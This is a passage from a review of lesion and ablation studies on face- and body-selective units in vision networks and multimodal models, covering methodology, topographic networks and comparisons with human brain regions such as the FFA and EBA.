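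People tend to recover much less well. Most of the children in Liu and Behrmann's review improved only a little, especially if their low-level vision also remained impaired. The network had several advantages. The damage was confined to one layer, so the 12 convolutional layers before it still delivered normal input. Retraining could adjust the rest of the network, and it used a very large set of photographs, each labelled with the correct name. Miao and Dobs add that the brain may become less able to reorganise as it develops. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on language in *Bridging Brains and Models*. They disabled parts of a language model to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, and then retrained the remaining parts.

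To find out how the network had recovered, Miao and Dobs lesioned the original filters again after retraining. In the runs where training could bring the filters back, removing the object filters impaired object recognition about as much as it had the first time, so the network had largely returned to using them. It returned to its face filters more fully when it retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that reusing the old filters is the quickest way to recover when a task is hard or when two tasks compete. This may be partly because the later layers still contained weights suited to those filters.

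When the network was retrained with its face filters off, it apparently recovered without taking over filters from the object task. Removing the original object filters after retraining still harmed object recognition about as much as before, which suggests that they were still used for that task. The recovery probably came from the remaining filters in the layer or from changes elsewhere in the network.

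Miao and Dobs did not identify which filters took over, and they name this as a key limitation. The network may have developed a new set of specialised face filters, or it may have spread the work across many filters that also serve objects. A new set would support the idea that training on both tasks favours segregation, since the network would have developed segregation twice. If the work was spread out instead, a network could identify people just as accurately without a separate set of face filters in that layer. Ranking the filters again after retraining and recalculating the segregation index would help to decide between the two.

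## Removing units because they prefer faces or bodies

Prince and colleagues chose units with a localizer, so removing them might have harmed nothing. This kind of lesion therefore tests whether a unit's preference reveals what the network uses it for. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues instead chose filters by how much harm their removal did, which made some harm certain.

### Silencing one preference at a time

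The network was the AlexNet that Prince and colleagues had trained with Barlow Twins. Because this training used no labels, the network could not classify images. To measure recognition, the researchers added a readout, a final layer that turns the network's outputs into a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and trained only that layer.

They also made the readout sparse, so that each category's score depends on only a few units. To do this, they added a penalty on the size of the weights to the usual training objective, −log p:

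L = −log p + λ Σ|w|

Here each w is a weight in the readout, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training shrinks any weight that contributes too little to offset its penalty. After training, 85.4 per cent of the weights were smaller than 0.001 in size, compared with 5.4 per cent without the penalty. The results also held with an ordinary readout, although a sparse one might make selective damage more likely, since most lesions can miss the few units that a category depends on.

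The researchers scored the network by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Before any lesion, this averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. They then set every face-selective unit in all seven layers to zero and tested the network, without retraining it, on 50 pictures from each category. They did the same for units selective for bodies, scenes and characters. For each lesion, they measured the change in accuracy on each of the 1,000 categories.

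The average correlation between the four lists was 0.02, and the correlation between the face and scene lesions was −0.21. The lists would have been similar if the lesions had mainly harmed whatever was already difficult. Prince and colleagues do not single out the correlation between the face and body lesions in their main account, but the six correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.13, so none can have been above about 0.3. The face and body lesions must therefore have harmed largely different categories.

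### The categories that suffered most

Prince and colleagues measured the severity of each lesion's damage on the ten categories it harmed most. Picking the worst ten out of 1,000 would normally exaggerate the harm, because some categories do badly on a particular set of pictures by chance. To avoid this, they chose the ten using half of each category's pictures and measured the harm on the other half.

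Removing the face-selective units lowered top-5 accuracy on that lesion's ten categories by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene-selective units raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. A lesion can raise top-5 accuracy because lowering a wrong category's score can move the right one into the top five. The effects of the other lesions were similarly one-sided.

| Units removed | Categories among the worst affected |
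|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Certain places, large objects |
| Character-selective | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

Some of these losses are easy to explain. People wear seat belts and clothes, so a face or body in the picture is a clue to the label. Padlocks and dust jackets often have writing on them. The losses for insects are more surprising. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains so little writing that units which prefer it also help recognize other things made of thin lines. They also mention evidence that a word-selective region of the human brain responds more to insects than to chairs or cars.

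### Activation as a predictor of loss

Prince and colleagues expected silencing a group of units to reduce accuracy most on the categories that had activated those units most. For each of four groups, they measured each category's average activation of the units in the intact network and compared it with the change in accuracy after silencing them. The correlation averaged −0.57 across the groups, so activation accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy change.

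As a control, they silenced random units, taking the same number from each layer. The harm then varied little from one category to another, and its correlation with activation was close to zero. The result for face-selective units also survived several changes of method:

| Face-selective units silenced | Correlation between activation and change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All that passed the t-tests | −0.61 |
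| All that passed the two-to-one rule | −0.61 |
| The most selective 1 per cent of units in each layer | −0.54 |
| Only those in the sixth layer | −0.60 |

Some of this relationship follows from the network's arithmetic. A unit with output a, connected with weight w to a unit in the next layer, adds w × a to that unit's total, and silencing it removes that amount. Silencing units that already output zero for a picture therefore changes nothing for that picture. Prince and colleagues also think the relationship arises partly because these layers pass on only positive outputs. A random group, by contrast, includes units with many different preferences, so most categories probably activate it to a similar degree, leaving little variation from which to predict harm.

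Despite the arithmetic, the correlation shows that the network's answers depend on the face-selective units, and for which categories. If the readout had ignored these units, silencing them would not have hurt performance, however strongly a category activated them.

In a further experiment, silencing the face-selective units in only the first five layers greatly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, and its response to other categories much less. The sixth layer's preference for faces therefore depends heavily on face-selective units in earlier layers.

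### Why the result is not prosopagnosia

In their plain-language summary, Prince and colleagues say the losses resemble the selective impairments of people with damage to areas such as the FFA. The comparison is fair in one respect, because different lesions impaired different abilities in the network, as they do in people. But the symptoms are not the same. People with prosopagnosia cannot tell whose face they are seeing, and the experiment did not test whether the network could identify individuals. ImageNet has no face category and no labels that name people.

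The network had to name things such as a dog's breed or the seat belt across someone's chest, and it did this worse without its face-selective units. The experiment did not directly test whether it could detect faces or sort them from objects. The closest human equivalent would be a patient who had lost the FFA and could no longer tell a beagle from a basset hound. But some people with severe prosopagnosia can still tell individual sheep apart, so human face regions may be less involved in recognising animals than these units are.

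The lesion may have harmed recognition of dog breeds because dogs' faces share features with human faces, and photographs of dogs usually show the face. This is more likely than the explanation that telling breeds apart requires fine distinctions, as identifying people does. Telling insects apart also requires fine distinctions, but insects were among the categories worst affected by the removal of character-selective units. Testing the network on pictures of dogs with their heads hidden would help settle this, because the lesion should do much less harm there if faces are the cause.

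The body lesion has the same limitation, because losing accuracy on clothing does not show that a network can no longer recognise a body, let alone tell one person's body from another's. The network also had few body-selective units to remove.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* comes closer to testing faces themselves. Silencing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the model's vision layers reduced its accuracy at naming the category "face" almost to zero, but had little effect on its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects. Silencing body-selective units barely affected its accuracy for faces. The researchers call this task "face identification", but the model only has to tell faces from other categories, not one person's face from another's, so the result does not reproduce prosopagnosia either.

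A closer test would be to add a readout for people's names to Prince and colleagues' network and then remove its face-selective units. Prince and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of training can support the recognition of individual faces at all. If the intact network identified people poorly, removing the units could lower its performance only slightly.

### Whether selectivity shows importance

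Several earlier studies seemed to show that selective units hardly matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units or whole filters one at a time from three networks trained to classify digits, small photographs and ImageNet pictures. They measured selectivity with an index that has the same form as the FSI but compares a unit's favourite class with all the others:

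SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the average response to the class that activates the unit most, and μ_rest is the average response to the remaining classes. In the digit network, the correlation between this index and the harm from removing a unit was only 0.095. In the network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could mislead people about how a network works.

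The class selectivity index measures selectivity for a single class, which can be very different from selectivity for faces. For example, a unit in the dual-task network, whose labels cover 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object, might output 1 for every face and 0 for every object. Its FSI would be 1, the highest possible. But each person is a separate class, so μ_rest would be 1,713/2,136, or 0.80, and the class selectivity index would be only 0.11. A study using this index would therefore count the unit as unselective, even though it separates faces from objects perfectly.

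Average accuracy can also hide what a unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed filters one at a time from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One filter responded to beds. Without it, average accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. When every category has the same number of test pictures, the change in average accuracy is

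Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₆₅) / 365

A loss of 23 points in one category lowers the average across all categories by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other categories can cancel that drop. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective filters reduced average accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected category. Both can be true because a filter that responds mainly to beds does little to help recognise most places.

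Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 categories makes any lesion seem more damaging. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of the filters' outputs and found the worst-affected category in the same way. Removing single filters did more harm, so the choice of category can't explain the whole effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly describes experiments in which some units mattered to most classes, others only to particular classes, and some to none.

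Like a greedy ranking, tests of single units can also miss filters that duplicate each other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the earlier results for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several units together. Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units with a shared preference and scored every category separately, so they could detect effects that earlier studies would have missed.

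Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to develop selective units at all. They added the average class selectivity index to the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity while a network learned. Discouraging it in an 18-layer network reduced the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy was still no worse than normal at an index of 0.12. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, eventually to about 25 per cent.

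A network might have kept its selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units, where the index could not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these became less selective too. Their results show that a network can learn to classify images well with much less class selectivity than usual, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The same distinction applies to Miao and Dobs's retraining experiments.

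Later work suggests that the importance of selective filters depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network as it learned ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the images, then fell in the early and middle layers. Removing selective filters from those layers did more harm early in training than later, but at every stage it did less harm than removing random ones. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and removing selective filters did more harm than removing random ones throughout training.

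Ranadive and colleagues also discouraged selectivity during training. Doing this from the start made the final network much less accurate, but starting after five passes through the training data hardly affected accuracy. They describe the selective filters that remain in the early and middle layers as largely left over from the beginning of training. Prince and colleagues' result for the sixth layer fits this account, since face-selective units there are close to the readout and silencing them alone produced nearly the same pattern of harm.

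A strong preference is therefore some evidence that a unit matters for the things it prefers, especially in late layers and when researchers remove similar units together, but it is a poor guide to the importance of a single filter. In the dual-task network, for instance, Lado and Dobs found only a weak correlation between filters' face selectivity and their rank in a lesion study.

### Why setting a unit to zero can mislead

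Training does not prepare later layers for a constant zero from a unit whose output is normally large. Suppose a unit's output a is always between 5 and 6, and a unit in the next layer computes

g = max(0, 4 − a)

For every ordinary picture, g is 0, but it jumps to 4 if a researcher sets a to zero. Because g never responded during training, training did not make its response useful, and that response may now change the network's answer in an arbitrary way.

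Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway, meaning one that an intervention activates but ordinary inputs never do. They found that three common ways of altering the internal activity of language models all pushed it outside its normal range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the change. But they also built a small network in which an intervention produced the expected answer through a hidden pathway, which would have misled anyone trying to learn how the network normally works.

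Researchers have tried several other replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to treat zero as neutral, and repeats its main experiments on language models with each component's average output instead. Researchers can also use the component's output for a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends both methods because they keep activity closer to normal and remove only the information that varies between inputs. In the example above, replacing a with its average of 5.5 would leave g silent.

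Fixing a unit's output at its average can do more harm than fixing it at zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their network for small photographs. One possible reason is that many units output 0 for most pictures. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for the one picture in ten that contains a face, and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1, an output it never produces, and fixing it there would give later layers a faint signal of a face in every picture. Fixing it at zero would match its usual output. Face-selective units may often behave like this, so zero was probably a reasonable choice for Prince and colleagues.

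A third approach is to search for the replacement constant that gives the network the lowest loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) shows that any extra harm from another constant or random replacement comes entirely from misleading the network, which the paper calls spoofing. Prince and colleagues varied which units they silenced but always set them to zero. Using the lowest-loss constant for face-selective units instead would show how much of the 53.2-point drop was due to spoofing.

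Even if zero is a normal output for each face-selective unit, silencing all of them at once can create an abnormal combination of outputs, which checking one unit at a time would miss. For a picture of a dog, other units would still respond to the fur, ears and collar while every face-selective unit was silent.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show how hard such problems are to detect. They added hidden pathways to language models and looked for interventions that reached the expected answer only through those pathways. On one of their two tasks, two common measures of how far an intervention pushes activity from normal did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. The pathways that were hardest to detect kept every unit within its normal range, so only the units' combined activity was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent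 of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. But in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successful interventions from one restricted search showed signs of the problem. All these interventions were designed to produce a particular answer, so the rates may be quite different for lesions in vision networks.

The random lesions of Prince and colleagues partly address this problem, because they must also have created unusual combinations of activity but didn't impair particular categories more than others. Abnormal activity in general therefore can't explain why accuracy fell most on dog breeds when the face-selective units were silent. It could still have made the losses larger, so the evidence about which categories depend on these units is stronger than the evidence about how much they do. One way to check would be to give the face-selective units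 the outputs they had for a picture of a teapot and see whether accuracy on dog breeds still fell by about 50 points.

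## Networks that place similar units side by side

The FFA is a region of the brain that a surgeon can remove, and an electrode inside it reaches mostly cells that prefer faces. The face-selective units of AlexNet or VGG-16 do not form such a region. Within one filter, neighbouring units receive neighbouring parts of the image, but the order of the filters is arbitrary. Swapping filters 17 and 18, along with the weights that later layers apply to their outputs, would not change any of the network's classifications. Researchers who silence face-selective units in such a network therefore choose them from a list rather than by location.

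In a topographic network, each unit has a position on a flat sheet, and training rewards neighbouring units for responding alike. This produces patches of units with similar responses. The patches look a good deal like those in the brain, but there is much less evidence that they make a network easier to intervene on.

### The spatial term

The training objective of a topographic network has two parts:

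L = L_task + α L_spatial

L_task is whatever the network would have minimised anyway, such as −log p for a network that classifies images, and α sets how much the layout counts. One common version of L_spatial uses two numbers for every pair of units i and j. The first, rᵢⱼ, is the correlation between their responses across a batch of images. The second is their closeness on the sheet, cᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + distance). The spatial term is then

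L_spatial = ½ (1 − corr(r, c))

where the correlation runs over all the pairs. The term is 0 if similarity rises in exact proportion to closeness, and 1 if it falls in exact proportion.

In an invented example, units A and B prefer faces and unit C prefers houses. The good layout places A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the bad one swaps B and C.

| Pair | Correlation of responses | Closeness, good layout | Closeness, bad layout |
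|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **L_spatial** | | **0.01** | **0.91** |

Real units cannot change places because researchers assign their positions before training, as *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes for one widely used family of models. So a network with the bad layout has to change its weights until the unit next to A responds to faces and the distant one does not. Making all the units respond alike wouldn't help, because the formula scores how similarity changes with distance, not how much there is.

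Other versions are trained with a spatial term that favours similar weights in neighbouring units. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes one such network, All-TNN, in which every unit has its own weights instead of sharing a filter's. All-TNN developed clusters of category-selective units in its last layer. An ordinary convolutional network did not, as expected, since its filters apply the same weights at every location. An otherwise identical version of All-TNN trained without the spatial term did not develop them either, so natural images were not enough to produce the map.

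Networks develop face-selective units even without a spatial term, and the term rewards similarity between neighbouring units, so face patches are not very surprising. The other patches that appear, and the effects of disturbing them, are more informative.

### Earlier topographic models

In 2020 Lee and colleagues trained a network with a term that drew units with correlated responses together, and it developed face patches that corresponded well to those of macaques. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, objected that this imposes the layout directly instead of deriving it from how brains are wired. They penalised long connections instead:

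L_wiring = Σ D² × W² / (1 + W²)

D is the length of a connection and W is its weight. Doubling the length quadruples the penalty, but strengthening a connection soon makes little difference, because the last factor is already 0.5 at a weight of 1 and can never exceed 1. The penalty therefore mainly discourages long connections, whatever their strength.

The wiring penalty produced little organisation on its own. Clusters for faces, objects and scenes appeared when Blauch and colleagues also imposed biological limits on the sign of connections, most importantly that connections from one area to the next could only be excitatory. The model had no cluster for bodies, and it was trained on datasets of faces, objects and scenes, with 100 categories of each.

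According to Carnegie Mellon University, damaging the model's face area greatly impaired its recognition of faces and slightly impaired its recognition of objects and scenes. Each face category was an individual person, so the lesion tested face identification, which most lesions of selective units do not test. The slight impairment for objects and scenes suggests that a cluster on the model's map need not be a self-contained module.

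Margalit and colleagues (2024) went back to encouraging nearby units to have correlated responses, and trained their network without labels. Its early layers developed maps of preferred orientation like those in the early visual cortex, and its deepest layer developed category-selective patches. In *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025) looked in that layer for clusters that prefer bodies, hands and tools. They found all three, but with weaker preferences than in the brains of three volunteers who saw the same 200 pictures. On an index with the same form as the FSI, the body cluster scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a body region in the brain. The scores for hands were 0.41 and 0.57.

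Part of the body preference came from texture. When Cortinovis and colleagues replaced the pictures with texforms, which destroy the overall shape, the body cluster's index fell to 0.23. Even so, 15 of the 25 texforms that activated the cluster most were made from photographs of bodies. The five categories compared did not include faces, so the scores do not show whether the cluster responds more strongly to bodies than to faces.

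Researchers can also add a layout after training. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a smooth map to the responses of a deep network. Regions for faces and scenes appeared on the map, which suggests that the organisation was already present in the responses and the map only laid it out in space.

### Topo-Omni

These models handled only images, and most gave each layer a separate sheet. Badr AlKhamissi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues avoided both limits with Topo-Omni, which they present in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They built it by adding a layout to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that takes in video, sound and text and answers in words.

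Topo-Omni adds a square matrix after each layer that turns the layer's outputs into values on a sheet, and a second matrix that reverses this. The sheets join into one surface, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them. Each unit in Topo-Omni is a position on this surface, and its value is a weighted mixture of the layer's original outputs. Saha and colleagues found that such mixtures can separate functions that individual units do not. Training can also adjust the mixtures to improve the map without changing what the model computes, because the second matrix undoes the first.

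The team trained the model on 4,364 videos, using the spatial term above with α = 20. For L_task, the model learned to reproduce captions that the unmodified Qwen model had written for the same videos, which kept its behaviour close to the original. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8 per cent and the original 43.4, so the layout did not measurably reduce performance.

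The researchers then showed Topo-Omni the videos from a human localizer. As with the scans, they used one part of the videos to find each cluster and another to measure its responses.

| Localizer comparison | Units in the cluster | d′ | Correlation with the human region's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | 339 | 0.36 | 0.88 with the FFA (p = 0.012) |
| Body parts against objects | 309 | 0.21 | 0.38 with the EBA (p = 0.29) |

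Both preferences are weak. Lado and Dobs counted a unit as face-selective only if its d′ reached 0.65, although the two studies may have calculated d′ slightly differently. The correlations compare average responses across the localizer's ten conditions, five visual and five auditory. With only ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual level, so the result for bodies does not establish either a match or a mismatch.

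The cluster's strong response to faces is a better reason to doubt that it corresponds to the EBA, which does not respond strongly to faces. In the terms used for individual units, the cluster is closer to mixed-selective than to body-selective.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched without starting from a face localizer. They grouped short film clips by content, used Topo-Omni's responses to decide where to divide the groups, and then looked in scans of 83 people for brain areas that distinguished one group from the rest. One group showed faces in interview-like settings and led to a face network on the underside of the brain, though not exactly where the FFA lies.

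### Suppressing and driving the face units

The finding that suppressing face-selective units nearly abolished the model's ability to name faces, while largely sparing bodies, scenes and objects, depends on what "suppressing" means. The researchers did not set the units to zero. For the chosen units, they calculated

v = (average activity for faces) − (average activity for the other categories)

and added λv to the units' activity while the model processed each test stimulus. A positive λ drives the units towards their usual response to faces, and a negative λ suppresses them.

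Suppose a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else, so that v is 2. With λ = −1, a face that would have produced 3 now produces 1, the unit's normal output for non-faces, and a house that would have produced 1 now produces −1. Suppression therefore removes the face signal and also gives later layers evidence that no face is there, so a model that could have recognised the face from its other units might fail to do so.

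For this reason, the experiment shows only that the model's answer depends heavily on the units. It does not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that they are necessary for perceiving faces. Fixing each unit at its average output would be a fairer test of necessity.

As a control, the team also suppressed units selective for bodies, scenes and objects, and accuracy on faces fell only modestly. General disruption therefore can't explain the collapse. The control is not perfectly matched, though, because the other three clusters all had weaker preferences than the face cluster. Since v is a difference between averages, they were probably suppressed less strongly.

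The researchers report only accuracy on faces after these control suppressions. We don't know whether suppressing the body units made the model worse at recognising bodies, so the experiment shows only half of a double dissociation. "Face" may therefore have simply been the easiest answer to disrupt.

Driving the units had the opposite effect. When the team pushed 15 per cent of the face-selective units towards their response to faces, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every stimulus, whatever it showed. Driving body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects, again perhaps partly because the pushes were smaller.

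Both experiments measured only which category the model gave as its answer, such as "face" for a picture of a house. The results therefore don't show whether suppression would stop the model from identifying whose face is in a picture.

### Whether the layout helps

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a spatial layout makes such interventions "anatomically targeted" because the selective units form compact clusters. This can be partly checked against a version of the model they trained on the same videos without the spatial term. That version had a similar number of selective units, with similarly strong preferences, but they were scattered across the sheet.

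The scattered units in the version without the spatial term resembled the human regions about as well as Topo-Omni's units did. The average rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the other version. Topo-Omni matched the FFA more closely, though even its match was not significant by this measure, and the other version matched the EBA more closely. The two versions also predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs almost equally well.

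The researchers do not report suppressing or driving the scattered units in the same way, though that would be the obvious next step. They acknowledge that a localizer makes similar lesions possible in ordinary networks, and the experiments of Prince and colleagues are an example. A program can change any list of units, however far apart they are, so placing similar units close together gives no clear advantage to someone editing a model.

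*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers trained vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories, varying the strength of a training term that favours similar weights in neighbouring units. For each of 20 categories, they found the 16 units that responded most, copied those units' activity from a picture of that category into the network as it processed another picture, and measured how much the category's score changed. They divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units.

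| Weight of the spatial term | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Random units would be 10.62 apart on average. The spatial term increased the effect of the chosen units, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at the highest setting. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by their responses, not their positions, and even at the highest setting the units were only 6.1 per cent closer together than in the ordinary network. At the middle setting, the effect had already risen by about a third, with no significant change in distance. Closeness on the sheet is therefore unlikely to explain the units' greater influence. More likely, the term gives many units similar weights, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

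Individual units were no more selective with the term than without it. The evidence for the increase is also weaker than the highly significant result suggests, because that test treated 60 combinations of category and network as independent, although they came from only three networks at each setting. A comparison of the networks' averages gave p = 0.08. The categories did not include faces or bodies.

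Layout matters much more when the tool itself is blunt. Electric current spreads through tissue, so an electrode changes the activity of every cell nearby. In Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, the simulated effect shrinks with distance d from the electrode:

effect at d = effect at the electrode × e^(−d/λ)

In this formula, λ is a distance that grows with the current. The effect falls to 37 per cent at a distance of λ and to 14 per cent at twice that distance. If neighbouring cells share a preference, the current pushes them all in the same direction, but if cells with different preferences are mixed together, the result is hard to interpret because the current affects them all at once. Magnetic stimulation in people is even less precise.

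Mehrer and colleagues trained topographic networks and recorded how cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques responded to 4,000 images. They moved a simulated grid of electrodes over the network's sheet to find the position where its responses best matched the recordings. Each real electrode then had a counterpart in the network, where the team could test stimulation before applying it to the monkeys. The monkeys chose which of two images matched one they had just seen, with and without stimulation. The predicted shifts in their choices correlated with the actual shifts (r = 0.53), although the predicted shifts were too large. In a further experiment, stimulation at sites picked using the network shifted one monkey's choices in the intended direction. The team could not repeat this with the other monkey because the signal from its electrodes had deteriorated.

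These predictions required a network whose units have positions, because otherwise there is no way to work out which units the current would reach. The strongest argument for topographic networks is therefore that they can model a brain in which someone plans to intervene. Nobody has yet shown that the layout adds anything to a localizer for finding and changing what an artificial network recognises.

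### Experts instead of regions

Some networks divide their work among separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, the experts, and a gate that sends each image to only a few of them. If one expert handled faces and another handled bodies, a researcher could switch either off without searching for individual units.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained convolutional networks without labels. Each network had 4, 8 or 16 experts and a gate that selected two of them for each image. The clearest division was between animate and inanimate things, and it reappeared across ten separately trained networks of each size. The study did not include a face or body localizer, so it does not show whether any expert would pass the tests for category selectivity.

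The study offers some indirect evidence about bodies. The researchers tried to predict the strength of each expert's output from 66 properties that people use when they judge how similar objects are. In the network with four experts, "body part-related" was the second most important property for one expert, after "animal-related". In the network with 16, it was the most important property for several experts. But the next property was the colour black for one of these and fine-grained pattern for another, and the fitted formulas explained only about 16 and 25 per cent of the variation in their outputs, respectively. None of the leading properties was specific to faces. These experts seem to respond to a mixture of features that includes body parts, similar to the varied dimensions that van Dyck and colleagues found in the EBA.

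The images that the gate sends to an expert are also a poor guide to what the expert responds to. One expert appeared to specialise in deer when Tangtartharakul and Storrs looked at ten categories, but a much wider set of pictures showed that it preferred grainy textures. Experts with quite different preferences were about equally good at separating most pairs of categories. Switching off an expert that receives many pictures of people might therefore do little to stop the network from recognising people, though the researchers did not test this.

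## How closely the units match the human regions

A localizer has only about six categories, so a unit and a brain region can both count as face-selective and still respond very differently to a dog, a doll or a person seen from behind. A stricter test is whether the units' responses to hundreds of ordinary photographs are correlated with the region's.

Two teams ran this test on the same 515 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset and reached seemingly opposed conclusions. Prince and colleagues concluded that units from a single network can account for the responses of all 11 category-selective regions they examined. Dipani and Ratan Murty concluded that selectivity in networks is distinct from selectivity in the brain. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams linked units to brain tissue.

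### Two ways of comparing

In symbols, an encoding model's prediction of the response of voxel v to image i is

ŷ(i, v) = b(v) + w(1, v) × a(1, i) + … + w(K, v) × a(K, i)

Here a(k, i) is the output of unit k for image i, K is the number of units, and b(v) is a constant. Researchers fit the weights on one set of images, use them to predict the responses to another set, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses. The fit can give some units large weights and others weights at or near zero.

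In the direct comparison, researchers take each image and average the outputs of all the face-selective units and, separately, the responses of all the FFA's voxels. They then correlate the two averages across images. They fit no weights, so every unit counts equally.

Both methods can be applied to a region's average response, but an average discards the pattern across voxels. Two photographs might produce the same average in the FFA by activating different parts of it. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) keeps this information. It is a table with a row and a column for every image, and each cell holds the distance between the patterns that two images evoke. Dipani and Ratan Murty used the Euclidean distance,

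d(i, j) = √Σₖ (a(k, i) − a(k, j))²

where the sum runs over the units or voxels. With 515 images there are 132,355 different pairs. Correlating a network's table with a brain region's shows whether the two treat the same pairs of images as alike, and nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which voxel.

### The case for a match

An encoding model is so flexible that it can predict a brain region's responses from units selective for the wrong category. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared predictions of FFA responses from the 100 most face-selective and the 100 most scene-selective units in one layer of AlexNet. With ordinary regression, both groups predicted the responses equally well.

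Negative weights explain this odd result. Suppose a voxel responds 3 to faces and 1 to scenes, while a unit outputs 0 for faces and 2 for scenes. The formula 3 − a, where a is the unit's output, reproduces the voxel's responses exactly, although the two have opposite preferences. When the researchers allowed only weights of zero or more, the scene-selective units predicted FFA responses much worse, while the face-selective units did about as well as before.

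Prince and colleagues therefore used sparse, non-negative weights in their main study, as van Dyck and Dobs later did. They also predicted each region's responses only from units with the matching preference. For each of eight people, they fitted the weights on 1,000 photographs, used another 1,000 to choose the best layer, and tested the result on the 515. The units came from the AlexNet trained with Barlow Twins, which they had also lesioned.

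| Region | Units used for the prediction | Average response, r | RDM, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-1, one of the two patches of the FFA | Face-selective | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| FFA-1 | All units in a layer of a network trained only on faces | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| EBA | Body-selective | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA), which prefers scenes | Scene-selective | 0.69 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.58 means the predictions account for about a third of the variation in the measured response, and 0.48 means about 23 per cent. Some of the remainder is noise in the scans, which these figures are not corrected for. The matching units nearly always predicted a region better than units with other preferences, and units from an untrained network did much worse.

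At present, it is hard to match the human regions much more closely with any network. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from scratch to reproduce the responses of the FFA, the EBA and two other regions. On new photographs, these networks reached about 65 per cent of the highest correlation the noise allowed, which was no better than a network trained on ImageNet with weights fitted afterwards.

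The network trained only on faces did poorly even though it had learned to tell 3,372 people apart and was about 84 per cent accurate on people it had not been trained on. The 515 photographs show all sorts of everyday scenes, and much of what the FFA does across such a set is probably to respond more when a face is present. A network that has only seen faces has had no reason to learn to tell faces from other things.

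Prince and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their units also account for differences in the FFA's response from one face to another, where a face-trained network might do better. They cite some evidence that it would not. In electrode recordings from 33 patients, a network trained on ImageNet matched the brain's RDMs more closely than a face-trained one did, even for picture sets of only faces.

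### The ceiling set by other people

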